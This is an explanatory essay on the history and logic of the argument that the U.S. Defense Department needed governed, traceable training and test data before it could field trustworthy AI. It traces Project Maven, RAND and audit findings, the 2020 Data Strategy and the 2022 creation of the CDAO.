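# Why data governance was framed as a precondition for trustworthy DoD AI

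## What the argument claims and how AI depends on its data

Data governance is the set of rules, roles, standards and oversight by which an organization manages its data from creation to disposal. From 2018 onward, officials in the United States Department of Defense (DoD, which has had the secondary title "Department of War" since September 2025) argued that the military could not have trustworthy artificial intelligence until it governed its data. Analysts outside the department, including some at RAND, argued the same. Two offices made this argument inside DoD. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), established in June 2018, was the department's central AI office, and the Chief Data Officer (CDO) was responsible for data policy across the department. A new office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) absorbed both in 2022.

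Discussions of this period often combine three claims. The first is that AI needs data, which is close to a truism for any system that learns from examples. The second is that trustworthy AI needs governed data, which is a stronger claim and needs an argument. The third is that DoD merged its data office with its AI office because of this need. This is a historical claim, and it could be false even if everything officials said about data and trust was true.

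The argument for governing data first rests on three claims. A model that learns from examples reflects those examples. A test of the model is only as good as the data in the test. Nobody can check a system against an ethical principle without tracing the data behind it. On this argument, DoD had to govern its data before it could build trustworthy AI. A hypothetical DoD detector that finds military vehicles in aerial pictures can illustrate each claim.

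### Training data

The detector learns what a tank looks like from pictures in which people have already marked the tanks, not from a written rule. This method, called supervised learning, covered the vast majority of DoD's uses of AI in 2023, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Each mark is a label, which gives the correct answer for an example. A labeler may give the whole picture one label ("military base"), draw a box around each tank, or outline each tank pixel by pixel. All of a program's labelers have to follow the same rule, whichever kind of label they use. If one labeler boxes a tank half hidden under netting and another leaves a similar tank unmarked, the detector is trained on contradictory examples.

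CSIS estimated that training requires tens of thousands of labeled images for each class of object ("vehicle") and again for each sub-class ("Russian T-72 tank"). Project Maven, which DoD launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, had 400 labelers working eight-hour shifts, according to Colin Carroll, a former DoD official who was with the project from the beginning. Carroll knew of no other DoD program with a labeling effort close to that size.

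A large number of training pictures does not make up for pictures of the wrong places. Maven supported operations in Africa and the Middle East, so its labeled pictures largely showed desert. One former official told CSIS that when that model is used in a snowy landscape, "the performance drops." The official gave no figures, but a well-known case shows how this can happen. Researchers at the University of Washington trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. It classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf on bare ground as a husky. A vehicle detector could similarly come to rely on sand, or on the shadows under a high sun, and tests would not reveal this as long as the test pictures came from the same desert.

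The Air Force had a similar problem in 2021. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One reported Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change. According to a later account in Military Times, the program was right roughly 25% of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong." He gave these figures in spoken remarks, so they are rough, but a user who saw only the program's confidence would have had no warning that it was usually wrong.

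The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study for the Air Force, distinguishes two properties that training data should have. Data are sound if each sample is a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and complete if the samples together cover everything it may meet. The committee judged completeness distinctly harder to manage, and warned that a model trained on incomplete data is unlikely to behave as expected in the field. Maven's desert pictures were sound but would have been badly incomplete for a war in the Arctic.

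### Test data

Test and evaluation (T&E) measures whether a system does what it should under the conditions in which people will use it. Testers need their own labeled pictures, kept away from whoever trains the detector, because a detector can do well on pictures it has already seen by memorizing them. Maven's test team therefore scored vendors' models on data the vendors never saw, in addition to looking at the vendors' own results, according to the National Academies committee.

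The precaution paid off in 2019–2020. A new version of a computer-vision model already in use scored worse than its predecessor, although every earlier update had brought an improvement. The team tried more test data and got the same answer. Users needed the update at once, so the team could either assume that the test was at fault and field the model, or hold it back until somebody could explain the result. They held it back. It turned out that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements had supplied an insufficiently tested algorithm. Had the team trusted its test data less, it might well have shipped the update. (One member of the committee that tells this story, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, had run Maven and then become the JAIC's first director, so it is partly an insider's account.)

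Withholding the pictures does not correct wrong labels on them. An example with invented figures shows how much wrong labels can matter. Suppose the detector has only to decide whether a picture contains a military vehicle, it is right on 95% of pictures, and 5% of the labels in the test set are wrong. Suppose also that the detector's errors and the labelers' errors are random and independent. The testers have only the labels to go by, so they count the detector as correct whenever it agrees with the label, which happens when both are right or both are wrong.

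0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905

The detector scores 90.5%, four and a half points below its true accuracy. If it had instead trained on the same labelers' work and learned to make errors on exactly the pictures they got wrong, it would match every label and score 100%. A flawless detector would score 95% on the same test.

Bad labels can therefore hide either good or bad performance. Random errors do less damage. If a detector's true accuracy is *a* and the label error rate is *e*, its expected score is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. Anyone who knows *e* can estimate *a* from the score, and as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a better detector still has a higher expected score than a worse one. Shared errors can't be corrected this way because the score doesn't reveal them. Finding them means having other people relabel a sample of the pictures, or looking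 up who labeled what and under which instructions.

### Provenance

That second route depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them. (DoD documents also use the word "pedigree.") For each vehicle picture, the record would give the sensor, the place and date, the labeler, the labeling instructions in force at the time, any later alterations, and the versions of the detector trained on it. If the detector starts to miss trucks in a northern winter, an investigator can use the record to count the snowy pictures in the training set, see whether one contractor's labelers treated snow-covered trucks differently, check that no test picture slipped into training, and find every other model that used the same batch. Without the record, the investigator can do little except collect new pictures and train again.

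In DoD, this record has to pass between organizations rather than stay within one company. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a journal for test specialists that one set of organizations develops DoD's AI systems while government organizations test them, which makes many of the methods from AI research inadequate for DoD programs. A tester outside the organization that built the model cannot simply ask a colleague which pictures went into it.

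Data ownership and access are another difficulty. CSIS wanted program managers to settle early whether the government or a contractor owns a dataset, and how developers will get operational data that another part of DoD probably holds. One senior executive told CSIS that negotiating data rights and sharing agreements was "the number one thing I spend my time on."

In 2023, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force did not sufficiently track, curate or protect its data, or store them in formats that AI developers and testers could readily use. The committee expected this to harm every part of AI development, including testing. It reported that successful commercial firms had invested early in organizing data so that their staff could easily form training sets. DoD and the Air Force, it found, had spent heavily on making data easier to find and access but lacked the rigor and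 tools to create and track datasets. The investigator in the example needs the records that such tracking would provide.

### The five ethical principles

DoD adopted its AI Ethical Principles on February 21, 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, had recommended them the year before. It had spent 15 months on the work, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and the principles apply in combat and outside it. The wording in the JAIC's *A Closer Look* comes to this:

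- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias."
- Traceable: the relevant staff adequately understand the technology, its development and its operation, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation."
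- Reliable: each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses," and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists.
- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The argument from data fits the "traceable" principle best, because that principle explicitly names data sources, and a source cannot be audited unless it has been recorded. Even here, data sources are one item on a list that also includes methods and design documents.

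The "equitable" and "reliable" principles depend partly on data. Bias in the vehicle detector may well begin in its training pictures, for instance if nearly all the civilian trucks in them come from one country, and a provenance record would let someone notice. But the designers also have to decide how many civilian trucks the detector may wrongly flag for each tank it finds, and no dataset will settle that. DoD cannot test reliability without sound test data, as the arithmetic above shows, but program managers and commanders must decide what the detector is for and forbid its use for anything else.

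The "responsible" and "governable" principles mostly concern things other than data. The first requires an officer's judgment, and the second requires a way to switch the detector off, which is a matter of engineering and command. "Governable" does involve some data work, because people can only notice unintended behavior if somebody records what the fielded system does. The National Academies committee wanted instruments on fielded systems for this purpose.

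The way DoD organized its work on the five principles also suggests that it treated data governance as one requirement among several, not as the precondition for all of them. In May 2021, the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum that sets out six tenets for putting them into practice (Department of Defense, 2021). The tenets cover governance of AI, the trust of its military users, acquisition, requirements, outside partnerships and the workforce, and none of them contains the word "data". The JAIC was to coordinate the work, and the CDO's office got a seat on the working council alongside more than a dozen others.

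### Necessary, sufficient and first

The chain supports the claim that governed data are necessary for trustworthy AI. It gives no reason to think they are enough, and the better analysts did not say they were. CSIS listed data as one of six inputs, along with a mission worth the effort, computing infrastructure, technical talent, feedback from users and a budget. In the case of Maven's bad update, the test data were good enough to reveal the fault, but the fault occurred because experienced people had left the vendor.

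The National Academies committee endorsed a definition of a trustworthy system that also covers more than data. Under this definition, from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for DoD, a system is trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Data strongly affect how the system performs, but whether people use it correctly depends more on their training and the design of the interface. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for measuring how well people and AI systems work together.

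The claim that data governance must come first is harder to defend than the claim that it is necessary. No organization can complete a dataset before it fields the system. Until an event happens, only simulations of it can be labeled, and CSIS noted that some kinds of military data may exist only in wartime. The committee treated it as certain that fielded models would encounter conditions missing from their training data. Its answer was to record what the system encounters, retrain the model, test it again, and send out the new version, repeating the cycle for the life of the model. Some governance has to be in place early, because without it nobody can collect and label the new images in an orderly way. But DoD could not finish governing its data before turning to AI, because some of the data it most needed would come from AI already in use.

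The chain also leaves open who should govern the data. Maven, a single program, set aside representative test data, checked data quality and ran its own labeling force. It started without a department-wide guide to testing AI and well before DoD's 2020 Data Strategy. Other Air Force projects also worked out their own methods, and the committee thought that these mostly followed sound commercial practice. But it objected that ad hoc methods are inconsistent and do not scale, and the case for a central authority over data depends mostly on that objection. The committee reproduced Government Accountability Office figures from an inventory of about 2021 that add up to more than 680 AI projects across DoD. Very few of those projects could have afforded 400 labelers.

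## 2018–2020: the case for governed data is made

DoD wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and released an unclassified summary in February 2019. The summary treated data mainly as something to share. In it, DoD promised a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services on which units across the military could build their own AI, and gave the JAIC the job of acquiring data and setting up unified stores. DoD wanted data and tools to be widely available because it expected the most important uses of AI to come from people in the field, far from any central laboratory.

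In the part of the summary on ethics and safety, DoD promised better testing, less bias, explainable outputs and research into AI that causes fewer accidents, but it did not mention training data, labels or provenance. The only thing it called a "precondition" for secure uses of AI was cybersecurity. DoD thus claimed from the start that AI needs data, but it had not yet claimed that trustworthy AI needs governed data.

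### From shared data to usable data

The first difficulty was obtaining any data. Government Executive's *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy to Speed AI* (2019) identified this as the main obstacle to the strategy. A month later, JAIC director Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, that the center would begin its work on predicting equipment failures with the H-60 helicopter, partly because enough data existed to train on.

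The JAIC did not control the AI budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it had to persuade the services to cooperate. Answering questions in *Senate Hearing 116-502*, Shanahan listed data among the inducements he could offer, along with money and tools. He used "governance" there to mean knowing what everyone was doing. DoD had counted 511 projects with AI as their primary focus in fiscal year 2018, and he could not yet tell whether they served a common purpose.

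By November he was talking about data quality. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s AI Problem Is ‘Dirty’ Data* (2019), he rejected the popular comparison of data to oil. He compared it instead to mineral ore, which is full of impurities and comes in types that can't be substituted for one another. Asked about DoD's existing data, he said, "I can't think of anything that is really truly AI-ready."

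Shanahan's evidence came from running Project Maven. The team had expected an easy start because DoD had tens of thousands of hours of video from real missions. But the video was on tapes that people had to go and collect, and DoD routinely discarded old recordings. Public image libraries were too clean to substitute for it, and a model trained on them failed in smoke, haze and cloud. The model also could not recognize camels from 10,000 feet, possibly because the team had too few pictures of them. The team tried using a model trained on ordinary camera footage on infrared, and it did not work. Only US nationals with security clearances could label the pictures, and somebody had to remove sensitive or graphic material before contractors saw them. Shanahan put Maven's initial accuracy at about 50-50.

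He pointed out that DoD already had more than a thousand data standards and that nobody enforced them all. He wanted policy and governance rather than another standard: an agreed definition of "AI-ready," light rules for describing data, and program managers who would look after a weapon's data for as long as they looked after its hardware. He named quality, provenance and fidelity as the problems with data from older systems, which brings him close to the argument for governed data. He was concerned with whether models would work and whether troops would keep using them. He said users became "cynical and disillusioned" if a model went six months without an update.

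Shanahan, however, did not think governance had to come first. Maven had put a rough version into the field, collected complaints and improved it. He expected AI to become "the driving force of change in how the department treats data." On that view, AI projects expose bad data and give people a reason to fix the data.

### What RAND and the auditors found

Congress had asked for a study of DoD's position in AI, and in December 2018 Shanahan commissioned one from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) drew on six historical case studies and 102 interviews: 59 in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. It assessed how well placed DoD was to build or buy, test, field and sustain AI at scale on six dimensions: organization, advancement (research,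 development and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent.

Data governance has a modest place in this scheme, as one of three components of the data dimension. A later brief on the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), lists the three in a table: data as a resource, governance of its collection and use, and infrastructure for storage and computing.

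Tarraf and colleagues at RAND found DoD "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions. Data were often lacking. Where data existed, they were hard to trace, understand, access or combine with data collected by other systems. The researchers also judged the state of the art in testing "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, especially in safety-critical systems, and noted that this problem extended beyond DoD.

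The two findings are connected because a tester has to examine the training data as well as the model, which is impossible if nobody can trace the data. But RAND also wanted DoD to advance the science of testing and to include a testing budget in every AI project. Those recommendations imply that the testing methods were inadequate too, so even perfect records would have left much of the problem unsolved.

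The JAIC paid for this study and had good reason to welcome RAND's first recommendation, that DoD should match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI. But RAND also faulted the AI strategy for having no baselines or metrics. A more serious limit is that the evidence came from interviews, which can establish that many people had run into bad data but not how often bad data made an AI system fail.

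The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) came out six months after the RAND report. The auditors had planned to examine the governance, protection and ownership of AI data, but found at the outset that DoD had no department-wide framework to examine. They instead assessed how far the JAIC had got in writing one and whether individual projects protected their data.

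The JAIC had made limited progress by March 2020. It had hired staff, started projects and adopted the ethical principles, but it had not begun the central repository of data and tools that the 2018 strategy called for, and it had no date for one. It also had no guide to classifying AI data and no reliable list of projects. An earlier DoD list had 456, some of them defunct, while the auditors counted 446. The lack of a common definition of AI made counting harder. One manager at an Air Force laboratory considered a missile project to be AI, but the project's own manager did not. JAIC officials said they had lacked the authority to coordinate anyone until October 2019, when the deputy secretary formally put their director in charge of coordinating AI.

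To check security, the auditors sorted the 446 projects into six groups, shuffled each group, and took the first project from each that met the legal definition of AI and used DoD data. This gave them one project from each of four services and two contractor-run projects. They found weaknesses at all six sites. For example, two of the services and one contractor did not enforce strong passwords, and one contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities.

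The auditors examined only six of 446 projects, in a sample they called nonstatistical, so their findings cannot be generalized to the rest. The Army objected that its project had about five and a half full-time staff and handled no sensitive data. The audit also addresses only part of the argument that trustworthy AI requires governed data. The auditors worried mostly about theft. An intruder could also alter labels and make the resulting model untrustworthy, but the auditors did not examine whether labels were correct or whether training data suited its purpose. They established that DoD was not governing its AI data, but did not determine how much worse its AI was as a result.

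DoD's chief information officer (CIO) answered for the JAIC and accepted most of the recommendations. He promised a twice-yearly review of AI projects and a repository within the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's planned shared platform. The Department of Defense Inspector General counted five of the seven recommendations to the JAIC as resolved, meaning that DoD had agreed to act. One of the two unresolved recommendations concerned the definition of AI. The CIO cited RAND's view that a single definition would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. The other concerned the classification guide, which the JAIC meant to limit to data it had produced or modified, while the auditors wanted a guide for all of DoD. The CIO also described nine new subcommittees on AI, including one for testing and one for responsible AI but none for data.

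### The 2020 Data Strategy

The framework for governing data came from the CDO's side of the department. DoD cleared its Data Strategy for release on September 30, 2020. The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* condenses the strategy into eight principles, four capabilities and seven goals. The goals' initials spell VAULTIS. The right-hand column of the table applies each goal to the hypothetical vehicle detector.

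| Goal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data they need | A developer learns that another command has winter drone video |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve the data | The developer gets the video through a standard interface |
| Understandable | Users can recognize content, context and applicability | A catalog entry gives the sensor, the place and the labeling rules |
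| Linked | Users can exploit relationships between data | A shared identifier connects each picture with its flight log |
| Trustworthy | Users can be confident in the data when they make decisions | Each picture keeps its pedigree, and somebody checks the labels |
| Interoperable | Producers and users represent data in the same way | "Truck" means the same thing in Army and Air Force labels |
| Secure | Data have protection from unauthorized use and manipulation | No outsider can copy or change the labels |

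RAND's four complaints about existing data (traceability, understandability, access and interoperability) each have a counterpart here. "Trustworthy" describes the data, mainly data that leaders use for decisions. One measure of progress toward this goal is that budget requests draw on data-based evidence, which has little to do with AI. Another is that data carry their lineage and pedigree throughout their life, which would matter a great deal to an AI tester.

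The strategy divides the work among three roles. Data stewards set policies on access, use, protection and quality. Data custodians enforce those policies, and functional data managers apply them and manage data quality day to day. DoD wanted people or, preferably, software to tag, store and catalog data when it was created, and again whenever someone combined two datasets. For Maven, this would have meant labeling the tapes with their origin as they came off the aircraft, instead of sending people to hunt for them years later.

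One principle, specific to AI, introduces "training-quality datasets," the pieces of information and associated labels that developers use to build models. The Department of Defense expected these datasets and the models to become its most valuable digital assets. It told the CDO to work with the services and agencies to create a framework for governing both throughout their life cycle. Governing models together with their data was an advance on the 2018 strategy, because an investigator needs both records to work out why a model fails.

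DoD also wanted to enforce its data policy by making compliance a condition of continued funding for future warfighting systems and a "gate" for authorization to operate, the formal approval a DoD information system needs before anyone may use it. But the data strategy has no deadlines and leaves the services and agencies to write their own implementation plans. RAND's complaint that the AI strategy lacked baselines and metrics would also have applied to the data strategy.

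Deputy Secretary David Norquist's foreword gives military competition as the main reason for all this. Adversaries were racing for superiority in data, he wrote, and "whichever side can better leverage data will gain military advantage." He told leaders to treat data as a weapon system. The strategy's first principle is that data are a strategic asset, and its three areas of focus are joint operations, decisions by senior leaders, and business analytics. Even the passage on training-quality datasets cites "algorithmic warfare" and the advantage that competitors would gain from compromised datasets, without arguing that well-governed data make AI safer.

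Ethics is a secondary theme. The third principle quotes the secretary of defense's February 2020 AI ethics guidance and calls on the CDO to champion the responsible use of data, and a later principle calls for care to minimize unintended bias. These passages connect data governance with the ethical principles, which the 2018 strategy had not done, but they are brief and do not explain how a catalog or a pedigree record would make a particular system more reliable or easier to audit.

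In practice the two justifications overlap a good deal. A commander who wants to win needs a detector that works in snow, and the same records help with both aims. They could come apart when sharing data quickly competes with checking them first. DoD made broad sharing the default, with exceptions for law, policy, security, privacy and ethics. Doubtful quality is not on that list. (In 2023 DoD replaced both strategies with a single one, the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023).)

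### Did DoD overrate volume and central control?

A critic could accept that AI needs data and still think that DoD was collecting and organizing far too much of it. With transfer learning, developers can take a model already trained on another large dataset and adapt it with a few hundred labeled examples. They can also generate training images in a simulator. If such methods work well enough, cataloging old video is a poor use of money. These methods would be especially useful for combat systems, for which RAND warned that data might be scarce.

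Proponents of data governance had allowed that AI's data needs might change. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, Danielle Tarraf, RAND's lead author, told the press that deep learning's success was "currently predicated" on large labeled datasets. By saying "currently", she left open the possibility that later methods might need less. Shanahan thought that the painful work of preparing data might look entirely different within a year. Since then, adapting large general-purpose models has become routine.

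This objection is a strong argument against needing large volumes of data, but a much weaker one against governing the data. Fifty wrong labels produce an error rate of 0.5% in a training set of 10,000 pictures and 10% in a set of 500, so each picture in a small dataset needs more careful checking. Transfer learning also makes provenance harder to establish, because the program inherits whatever was in the original collection, which may belong to a company that will not disclose it.

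Nor do these methods do much to reduce the need for test data. If a detector is right on a proportion *a* of pictures, and testers measure this on *n* randomly chosen pictures with correct labels, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For a detector that is right 90% of the time, a test on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and a test on 900 has a margin of about two. Testers who want the smaller margin separately for desert, snow, forest, haze and night need 900 pictures for each, or 4,500 in total, no matter how few the developer used for training. Simulated pictures aren't enough, because testers also need to find out whether the simulator resembles the real world.

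The case against central curation is better. Shanahan himself doubted that DoD could ever have a single standard interface, because its data and the ways it used them were too diverse. The director of the Army's AI task force told the auditors that DoD should not have a one-size-fits-all policy for collecting, managing and sharing AI data, and that a university partner should not have to follow the same protective measures as a deployed system. The people who know what a sonar recording or an engine log means are usually the ones who work with it. Central storage would also let a thief find the data in one place.

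But data can be governed without being kept in one warehouse or one format. The Data Strategy called for people to resolve data issues at the lowest level possible, and Shanahan proposed a minimum set of common tags, to which each mission could add its own. The Army director wanted overarching guidance from the JAIC on protecting AI data. They disagreed about how much had to be common. A short list seems defensible: where the data came from, who labeled them and by what rules, who may use them, and which models have trained on them.

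Even a short list needs somebody to enforce it, because the extra work and the benefits fall to different people. When a drone squadron tags its video, for example, a developer in another service gets most of the benefit. Shanahan offered inducements in 2019, and the Data Strategy added the threat of withholding approval or money. The CDO could not carry out that threat alone. Under the strategy, the CDO would issue guidance, and the CIO would promote compliance through powers over technology investments, policy and budget certification.

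## 2021–2022: the data office and the AI center are merged

The CDO depended on the CIO because Congress had placed the CDO under the CIO. DoD's first CDO, who took the job in 2018, worked in the office of the chief management officer. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress moved the post to the CIO's office, made the CDO responsible for "common, usable, Defense-wide data sets", and gave the CDO access to all DoD data, including warfighting and back-office data.

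CIO Dana Deasy then wrote to Norquist of an "urgent" need to strengthen data governance, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon racing to establish new chief data officer within CIO's office*. Deasy planned an office of about ten people. Its first priority would be to fit data policy to "all-domain operations against a capable adversary." He mentioned AI once, in a list with cloud computing, communications and cyber investments. Two years later, DoD moved the office out of the CIO's organization and merged it with the JAIC.

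### The data decrees

David Spirk, the next CDO, was interested in the quality of data as well as its supply. In March 2021 he was helping to design a dashboard that would grade data green, yellow or red for completeness and consistency (Vergun, 2021, *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy*). The grades were meant to help DoD's managers make decisions, and would not necessarily help an AI developer. A table is usually considered complete when no entries are missing, so a fully cataloged collection of 10,000 desert pictures would be graded green for completeness even if it showed no other terrain.

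On May 5, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued five "data decrees" in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). They amount to the following:

1. Share data as widely as possible and obtain the rights to use it, since all DoD data is a resource for the whole department.
2. List data in a federated catalog, along with common specifications for interfaces.
3. Give other systems automated, machine-readable access, using industry-standard technology that no vendor owns.
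4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Follow industry's best practices for controlling access, encrypting data and monitoring its use.

Under these rules, the developer of the hypothetical vehicle detector could find another command's winter video, have the right to use it, and load it without buying the original contractor's software. But nobody would have to check the labels or record the rules the labelers followed. Hicks told leaders to make data meet all seven VAULTIS goals, including "trustworthy," but none of the decrees deals with accuracy or pedigree.

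The memo hardly deals with AI. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears only in the JAIC's name, in a passage where Hicks asked the center to help the CDO close interoperability gaps. She reaffirmed the AI ethical principles the same month in a separate memorandum.

Hicks also restated the CDO's right to access all DoD data, which Congress had already granted, and gave the CDO a role in settling data-sharing disputes. She made Advana, an analytics platform, the single authoritative source for senior leaders and required the CDO's approval to use any other platform.

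In May 2021, Hicks then asked for an assessment, due July 1, of making the CDO independent of the CIO. The CDO would become a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who advise the secretary of defense directly, and DoD would consolidate the data work scattered across the secretary's office. She did not raise the possibility of merging the data office with the JAIC.

### Joint teams, then a joint office

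DoD first combined its data and AI work in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. On June 21, in DoD's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021), Hicks launched an initiative to send each command a team to help organize its data, with the first to arrive within 90 days. A team of AI experts, due by the end of the year, would bring tools for combining sensor readings, assigning forces and planning. Hicks justified sending both kinds of team by pointing to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), DoD's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services so that commanders can act faster than an opponent.

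Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) on December 8, 2021, in a memo later attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). She wrote that DoD had made progress with data, AI and digital services, but that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed to accelerate decision advantage." The new office would succeed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). It would also oversee the work of the Chief Data Officer (CDO) and the Defense Digital Service, a small organization that builds software quickly for urgent problems.

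The office opened on February 1, 2022. By then Hicks had moved Advana into it from the comptroller. The CDAO would report directly to her and lead strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI. The job came with the CDO's right of access to all DoD data, the JAIC's authority to sign contracts, and special hiring powers.

In a second memo that day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks separated the CDAO's duties from those of other senior officials. The CIO kept networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The under secretary for research and engineering kept policy for research and early prototypes, while the CDAO would lead the adoption of data and AI from operational prototypes onward. In one sentence, Hicks also gave the CDAO the lead on policy for Responsible AI and for AI assurance, which means establishing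 justified confidence that a system will work as intended. That sentence and a phrase about using data responsibly in international work are the only text on trustworthy AI in the three memos.

The assignment put data policy and Responsible AI policy under one official, who could make provenance records part of the evidence for fielding a model. But the assignment is weak evidence of why Hicks created the office. The JAIC was already coordinating DoD's work on the ethical principles, so its successor would probably have inherited that job whatever the reason for the merger.

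### The CDO's reporting line

Hicks could not put the CDO under the CDAO because section 903(b)(3) of the fiscal 2020 act required the CDO to report through the CIO. Instead, she transferred the CDO's staff to the new office and declared the CDO "operationally aligned" with it, while the CDO continued to report through the CIO. She also told the CDAO to draft a change to the law.

At first this mattered little in practice, because Hicks had also made the CIO, John Sherman, acting CDAO. The awkward arrangement would begin when someone else took over as CDAO. Craig Martell, Hicks's choice for the permanent post, had not started by mid-May.

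Congress removed the obstacle on December 23, 2022. ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) reproduces the provision, which strikes the paragraph about the CIO. The version now in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* keeps the CDO's access to all DoD data and responsibility for common datasets, but does not specify a superior for the CDO. This left DoD free to have the CDO report to the CDAO, though Congress did not require it.

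Elsewhere in the same section, Congress turned a pilot program for AI data repositories into an ongoing requirement. DoD would have to set up collections of data useful for developing AI and open them to suitable public and private organizations, with the stated purpose of improving AI software that DoD might buy. The provision wrote the claim that AI needs data into law, but added nothing about checking the data.

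In *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521* (ETO AGORA), Congress allowed the CDAO to "access and control" data belonging to any part of DoD. It also created a council under the CDAO whose duties include keeping a scorecard on the data decrees and issuing guidance on AI ethics and unintended bias. The same people would oversee both subjects, but Congress listed them as separate duties and did not make compliance with the decrees a condition for fielding AI.

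### What the JAIC bought

The JAIC had begun acting on the argument about data a year before the merger. Lt. Gen. Michael Groen became its director in October 2020, and the center shifted from building AI products to preparing the rest of DoD to adopt them, a change officials called "JAIC 2.0." Jacqueline Tame, the acting deputy director, said that after two and a half years of assessing DoD's readiness, the necessary building blocks "are not there yet," according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Jane Pinelis, the head of testing, considered data readiness one of the biggest obstacles to fielding AI.

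The center's remedy was to set up contracts that any part of DoD could use. One of them, Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development, was for companies to prepare data for AI. The JAIC invited bids in spring 2021 for up to $241 million of work over five years (Nextgov, *Pentagon AI Hub Issues $241M Data Readiness Contract*, 2021). The first winners, LMI and MORSE Corp, announced their selection the following March (Defense News, *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal*, 2022). The services include labeling, synthetic data, security and "data representativeness" (Edwards, *NT Concepts Holds Spot on JAIC Ordering Agreement for AI Data Readiness*, 2022). The representativeness service addresses the problem with Maven's desert pictures, since a program could hire a company to find out which climates were missing from its training set.

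The other agreement covered testing. The JAIC asked for bids in February 2021, with an overall ceiling of more than $249 million. A year later it confirmed awards to 79 companies, each worth up to $15 million, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (2022). GovCon Wire's *JAIC Announces Selection of 79 Vendors for AI Test & Evaluation BPA* (2022) described the purpose as supporting "ethical and responsible AI systems." A later fact sheet from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists developing and curating datasets among the services, so a program could pay an independent company for test images that the system's developer had never seen.

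The sums are limits on orders and show little about what DoD spent. Seventy-nine awards of $15 million would total $1.185 billion, almost five times the overall ceiling in the original request. The agreements only made the services easier to buy, and a program manager who did not want to pay for relabeling or an independent test set could do without them.

Pinelis promoted the agreements mainly as a way to get technology "into the warfighters' hands" and across the "valley of death," the gap in which prototypes fail to become fielded systems. But they were also among the most practical steps DoD took toward better training and test data in these years. The JAIC designed them while the CDO was still in a different organization, so DoD did not need the merger to start paying for data labeling and testing.

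### What officials gave as the reason

A senior official who briefed reporters in December 2021 blamed DoD's office structure. The CDO, the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service were each working "as if the others don't exist," the official told Federal News Network, so DoD was failing to combine their work. Nobody was setting priorities where their jobs overlapped or left gaps. The official added that industry normally separates data, analytics and AI from the CIO's office.

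The merged offices would "create a tech stack that lets us integrate data, software and AI," the same official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon creates new overseer for innovation*. Each layer of a technology stack relies on those below it, so the official was assuming that AI needs data. Neither outlet's account of the briefing mentions reliable models, biased data or the ethical principles.

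The JAIC's work overlapped with the CDO's job of setting data policy. In early 2021 the JAIC was leading a department-wide group on ontologies, which are shared definitions that let people connect datasets. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May 2022 that her colleagues had found about 21 working groups with oversight of the new office's subjects and had begun to close some of them (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

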